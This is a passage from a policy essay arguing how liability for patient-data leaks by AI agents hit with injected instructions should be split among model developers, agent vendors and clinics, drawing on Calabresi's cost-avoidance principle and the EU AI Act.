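The case for placing more duties on the companies that make agents starts from a principle that the legal scholar Guido Calabresi made famous in 1970: the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever can avoid it most cheaply. A model developer can protect every clinic with one improvement to a language model that the clinics can't retrain themselves. In the public competition on injected instructions, attacks succeeded 17 times as often against the weakest model as against the strongest, so training clearly matters. The developer also sees far more failures than any clinic does and is much less likely to lack the money to pay a court judgment.

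One argument against making the model developer pay for every leak is that the deployer chooses what the agent can access. A clinic decides whether its agent can open one record or 4,000, and it would have less reason to choose the smaller number if the developer were liable. The developer also doesn't know whether a chart is going to the patient's surgeon, who may need it, or to her employer, which could be a serious breach of privacy. If it had to pay for every leak, it might refuse to serve clinics or charge careful ones for the mistakes of careless ones.

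Both arguments are right about different precautions, which is a reason to make each party responsible for the precautions it controls. The model developer could be responsible for how well the model resists injected instructions and for reporting leak rates honestly. The vendor could be responsible for the default settings, the separation of memory and the tools the agent can reach. The clinic would be responsible for what it connects to the agent, whom it allows the agent to contact and whether anyone reads the logs.

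European law already has a structure of this kind. Nannini and colleagues explain that when an agent is built on another company's model, the EU's AI Act regulates the model and the system separately, and the model's provider, the system's provider and the deployer can each have different obligations. They argue that the system provider's most basic task is to make an exhaustive inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. A vendor is much better placed to do this than a clinic with one office manager, and the clinic could use the inventory to decide what to switch off.

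The Act's high-risk duties have not yet taken effect, however, so the division depends mainly on contracts, in which vendors and developers cap what they owe. A legislature could change the vendor's financial incentives without dictating how agents are designed by forbidding caps on liability for leaks that result from the vendor's own defaults. In the example of the 1,000 clinics, the vendor would then face $4.4 million in expected losses instead of $120,000, and the $200,000 fix would clearly be worth making. The clinic would still bear the cost if it had overridden a safe default and opened every chart to the agent.
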